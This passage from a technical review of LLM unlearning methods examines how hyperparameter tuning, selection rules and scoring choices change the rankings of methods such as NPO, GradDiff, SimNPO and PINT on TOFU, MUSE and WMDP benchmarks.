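| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks last when the score includes privacy, but first when privacy is left out. Six of the eight methods also outscore the retain model without privacy. (The retain model's 0.47 follows from its forgetting and utility scores; the published table repeats 0.58.) The selection rule therefore favored over-unlearning, and the main ranking penalized the chosen runs for it. A milder GradDiff run from the same search might have placed much higher.

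When the rule for selecting a run doesn't match the final score, a better search can even lower that score. SimNPO's selected run forgot roughly as much as the retain model and kept all of its utility. Any run that forgot more at the same utility would have ranked higher under the rule, so none of the 24 combinations can have produced one. A wider grid might have produced such a run, which would probably have scored worse on privacy, so SimNPO may have ranked first partly because its grid was narrow.

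Methods that forget very different amounts can also get the same harmonic mean. NPO and IdkNLL both score 0.15 when the mean includes privacy, but NPO forgot more than the retain model, while IdkNLL forgot almost nothing.

### NPO in two tuned comparisons

Choi and colleagues also ran NPO on the one-billion-parameter Llama model and combined forgetting, privacy and utility, but their result is far better than the one in OpenUnlearning. The next table shows their AdamW run on forget10. Dorna and colleagues say they used that split to test measures, and they probably used it for the ranking as well.

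| Comparison | Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenUnlearning | NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| OpenUnlearning | Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Optimizer comparison | Original | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Optimizer comparison | NPO | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Optimizer comparison | Retain model | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

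The combined scores of 0.15 and 0.69 are not directly comparable because they are on different scales. Dorna and colleagues divide utility by the original model's value, so an undamaged model scores 1, while the original model in the optimizer comparison scores 0.61. The forgetting scores of the two retain models also differ by a factor of two. However, each NPO run can be compared with the retain model in its own comparison.

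In the optimizer comparison, NPO forgot almost exactly as much as the retain model and came close to it on privacy. In OpenUnlearning, NPO forgot much more than the retain model, and its privacy score fell below the original model's, so by that measure unlearning made the model less like one that never saw the data.

The selection rule could explain much of this. The better result used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the range that Dorna and colleagues searched, so their grid may have included a similar run that they did not select. A rule that counted privacy would have favored such a run. GradDiff's privacy score was likewise much lower in OpenUnlearning (0.003) than in the optimizer comparison (0.78), where its combined score was 0.57.

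A well-tuned baseline can also shrink a new method's lead. With NPO on forget05, SOAP, the best of Choi and colleagues' matrix-based optimizers, beats AdamW by 0.13 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger. On forget10, where they chose AdamW learning rates two to three times higher, the leads are 0.00 and 0.01. Sophia, which is not matrix-based, comes within 0.01 of SOAP for both models on forget05. Most of SOAP's gain with NPO therefore comes from a weak AdamW baseline. GradDiff gains more from SOAP, which beats the better of AdamW and Sophia by 0.03 to 0.08.

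### Matching retention before comparing forgetting

When one method forgets more and another retains more, neither is clearly better. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, bring all methods to a similar level of retention and then compare only how much they forget. They average each unlearned model with the original, as EfficientSoup does, and give the unlearned model the largest share that still keeps at least 90 percent of the original extraction strength on the retain set for Llama 2, or 95 percent for Phi-1.5. The method with the lowest extraction strength on the forget set then wins.

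Averaging makes it easier to compare NPO and KL minimization on Llama 2 and forget05. Before averaging, NPO scored 0.50 on the retain set and 0.09 on the forget set, while KL minimization scored 0.20 and zero. After averaging, both scored 0.72 on the retain set, and KL minimization won narrowly, with a forget score of 0.095 against 0.110 for NPO.

Wang and colleagues compared six methods in twelve cases, covering two models, three TOFU splits, and both original and paraphrased answers. NPO won two cases, and gradient ascent, GradDiff or KL minimization won the other ten. They conclude that these older methods remain competitive if the retain loss has the right weight. They also warn that some wins for plain gradient ascent may reflect over-unlearning, because its forgetting carries over poorly to paraphrases.

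The count of ten to two overstates the older methods' advantage, since three of them compete against NPO alone. NPO forgets more than GradDiff in seven of the twelve cases, but KL minimization beats NPO in eight. The comparison with KL minimization is more informative because both methods use the same kind of retain loss.

RMU may not have had a fair test. Wang and colleagues tuned its layer and steering coefficient but used the same learning rate for every method on a given model. RMU's final scores come from averaging each unlearned model with the original, but before averaging, every chosen run had collapsed, scoring zero on both the retain and forget sets.

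The other methods could also have been tuned further. GradDiff, KL minimization and NPO each used a single retain weight for both models and all splits. On Llama 2 with the forget05 split, raising NPO's weight from 20 to 50 lowers its forget score from 0.110 to 0.044, below anything KL minimization or GradDiff reached with the original answers. If each method could use its best published setting in each case, the winner among gradient ascent, GradDiff, KL minimization and NPO would change in seven of the twelve cases. GradDiff or KL minimization would still win ten, though picking the best of many single runs favors lucky ones.

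Tuning one method further can matter as much as switching methods. With Llama 2 on forget05, early stopping lowered KL minimization's forget score from 0.095 to 0.023. On forget10, a higher temperature (which flattens the predicted probabilities during training) lowered it from 0.279 to 0.073. GradDiff had previously had the best forget10 score, 0.098, but Wang and colleagues did not try either change on it.

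Their tables also happen to include a test of noise, because they tuned NPO in two steps and both steps included the combination of β = 0.5 and a retain weight of 1. On Llama 2 and forget05, the two forget scores for this combination are 0.50 and 0.61. Only three wins in the original comparison are larger than this difference of 0.11.

Dorna and colleagues object that this comparison relies entirely on extraction strength, which does not penalize over-unlearning or check whether answers to forget questions are fluent. Their results suggest that this matters, since GradDiff ranks first until privacy is added to the score. The two studies are compatible because GradDiff can do well on metrics that reward deeper forgetting and poorly on those that reward resemblance to a retain model.

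### Comparing frontiers instead of single runs

*Forget What Comes Next* compares the whole frontiers of PINT and six older methods on the three TOFU splits, both parts of MUSE, two parts of WMDP, and a test with "Gaussian poisons". For that test, the model was first trained with random noise added to some of its input. Unlearning succeeds if a statistical test can no longer detect a trace of the noise.

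The search covered about 2,400 configurations and took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. Outside the poison test, the researchers started from published settings and widened each range until the runs spanned from an almost unchanged model to one that had forgotten enough. They added values wherever a small change in a setting had a large effect. This protects well against grids that stop too soon.

They summarize each frontier by the area under it. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target level, and utility is measured as a fraction of the original model's utility, capped at 1. A method that keeps all its utility up to a forgetting level of 0.5 and 60 percent of it from 0.5 to 1 has an area of 0.8. Training on the retain set lifted NPO and UNDIAL above the original model's utility on TOFU, and the cap removes credit for that gain.

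PINT's average area is 0.95, and no other method exceeds 0.90. PINT is best or within 1 percent of the best in six of the eight settings, so its lead holds on average after a thorough hyperparameter search, but not in every setting.

The largest gap is on the Gaussian poisons. Once the noise is undetectable, PINT keeps 91 percent of the original utility, while the best older method keeps 63 percent. But this was also the smallest search, with nine runs per method, although the researchers evaluated every run at many points during training. The average has six parts, with the three TOFU splits counted as one, so a lead of 0.05 in the average equals a lead of 0.30 summed across the parts. A large gap on the poisons could account for much of that sum.

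Comparing frontiers also doesn't remove noise. All runs within a benchmark shared one seed, and a frontier consists of the best runs, so it favors runs that did well by luck. Frontiers also don't show which measure of forgetting to use, and the choice affects the results. On MUSE's news articles, with every method, the model loses at least a third of its utility before it answers questions as poorly as the retain model. If forgetting is instead measured by word-for-word reproduction, PINT reaches the retain model's level with 91 percent of utility left, compared with 83 percent for gradient ascent and 68 percent for RMU.

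### Which wins held

Some newer methods keep their lead under tuning, and PINT is a good example. Yüce and colleagues' ATWU is a weaker example because, after their hyperparameter search on forget10, it led on the larger Llama model but fell behind JensUn on the smaller one.

In both cases the method's own developers ran the search. They chose the benchmarks, the ranges and the final score, and they already knew where their method worked well. Martin Pawelczyk, a coauthor of the PINT paper, also led the work that introduced the poison test for unlearning. None of this makes the results wrong, but an outside search is stronger evidence. In an outside search by Yüce and colleagues, JensUn clearly beat GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO on forget10, although the same settings failed on forget01.

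The table collects the wins that tuned or matched comparisons have retested.

| Win | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RMU over KL minimization at a shared rate of 10⁻⁵ | GEMMU, LLaVA, chosen rates | reversed |
| MANU over GradDiff | GEMMU, both models | reversed, with different data |
| NPO over GradDiff | optimizer comparison, AdamW | held in three of four cases; GradDiff ahead by 0.01 in the other |
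| NPO over GradDiff | OpenUnlearning | held with privacy, reversed without |
| NPO over GradDiff | matched retention | held in seven of twelve cases |
| NPO over GradDiff | GEMMU, both models | reversed, but NPO probably had no retain loss |
| SimNPO over NPO | OpenUnlearning | held with privacy, reversed without |
| SimNPO over NPO | search by Yüce and colleagues, forget10 | reversed on the 1B model, held on the 8B model |
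| SOAP over AdamW, with NPO | optimizer comparison | 0.11 to 0.13 on forget05, at most 0.01 on forget10 |
| JensUn over GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO | search by Yüce and colleagues, forget10 | held |
| PINT over six older methods | frontiers from its developers | held on average and in most settings |

NPO's advantage over GradDiff has been tested more than any other reported win, and whether it survives tuning depends on how the methods are scored. NPO tends to win when the score includes resemblance to a retain model, while GradDiff does better when the score rewards erasing as much of the forget set as possible. The EfficientSoup results showed that averaging GradDiff's weights with the original model's can raise its score further. The claim that NPO beats GradDiff is therefore too broad unless the score and dataset are specified.

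None of these comparisons measures how often published wins fail under tuning. The table can't provide that rate either, because most of its rows come from papers written to question older rankings or to support a new method. A fair estimate would need a random sample of published wins. Each retest could tune both methods with 27 runs each, then repeat each chosen setting with five new seeds, for a total of 64 runs. At 20.5 minutes per run, the time Yang and colleagues report for NPO on a one-billion-parameter model, a retest would take about 22 GPU-hours. Fifty retests would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, roughly half of what the PINT comparison used, and would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points.
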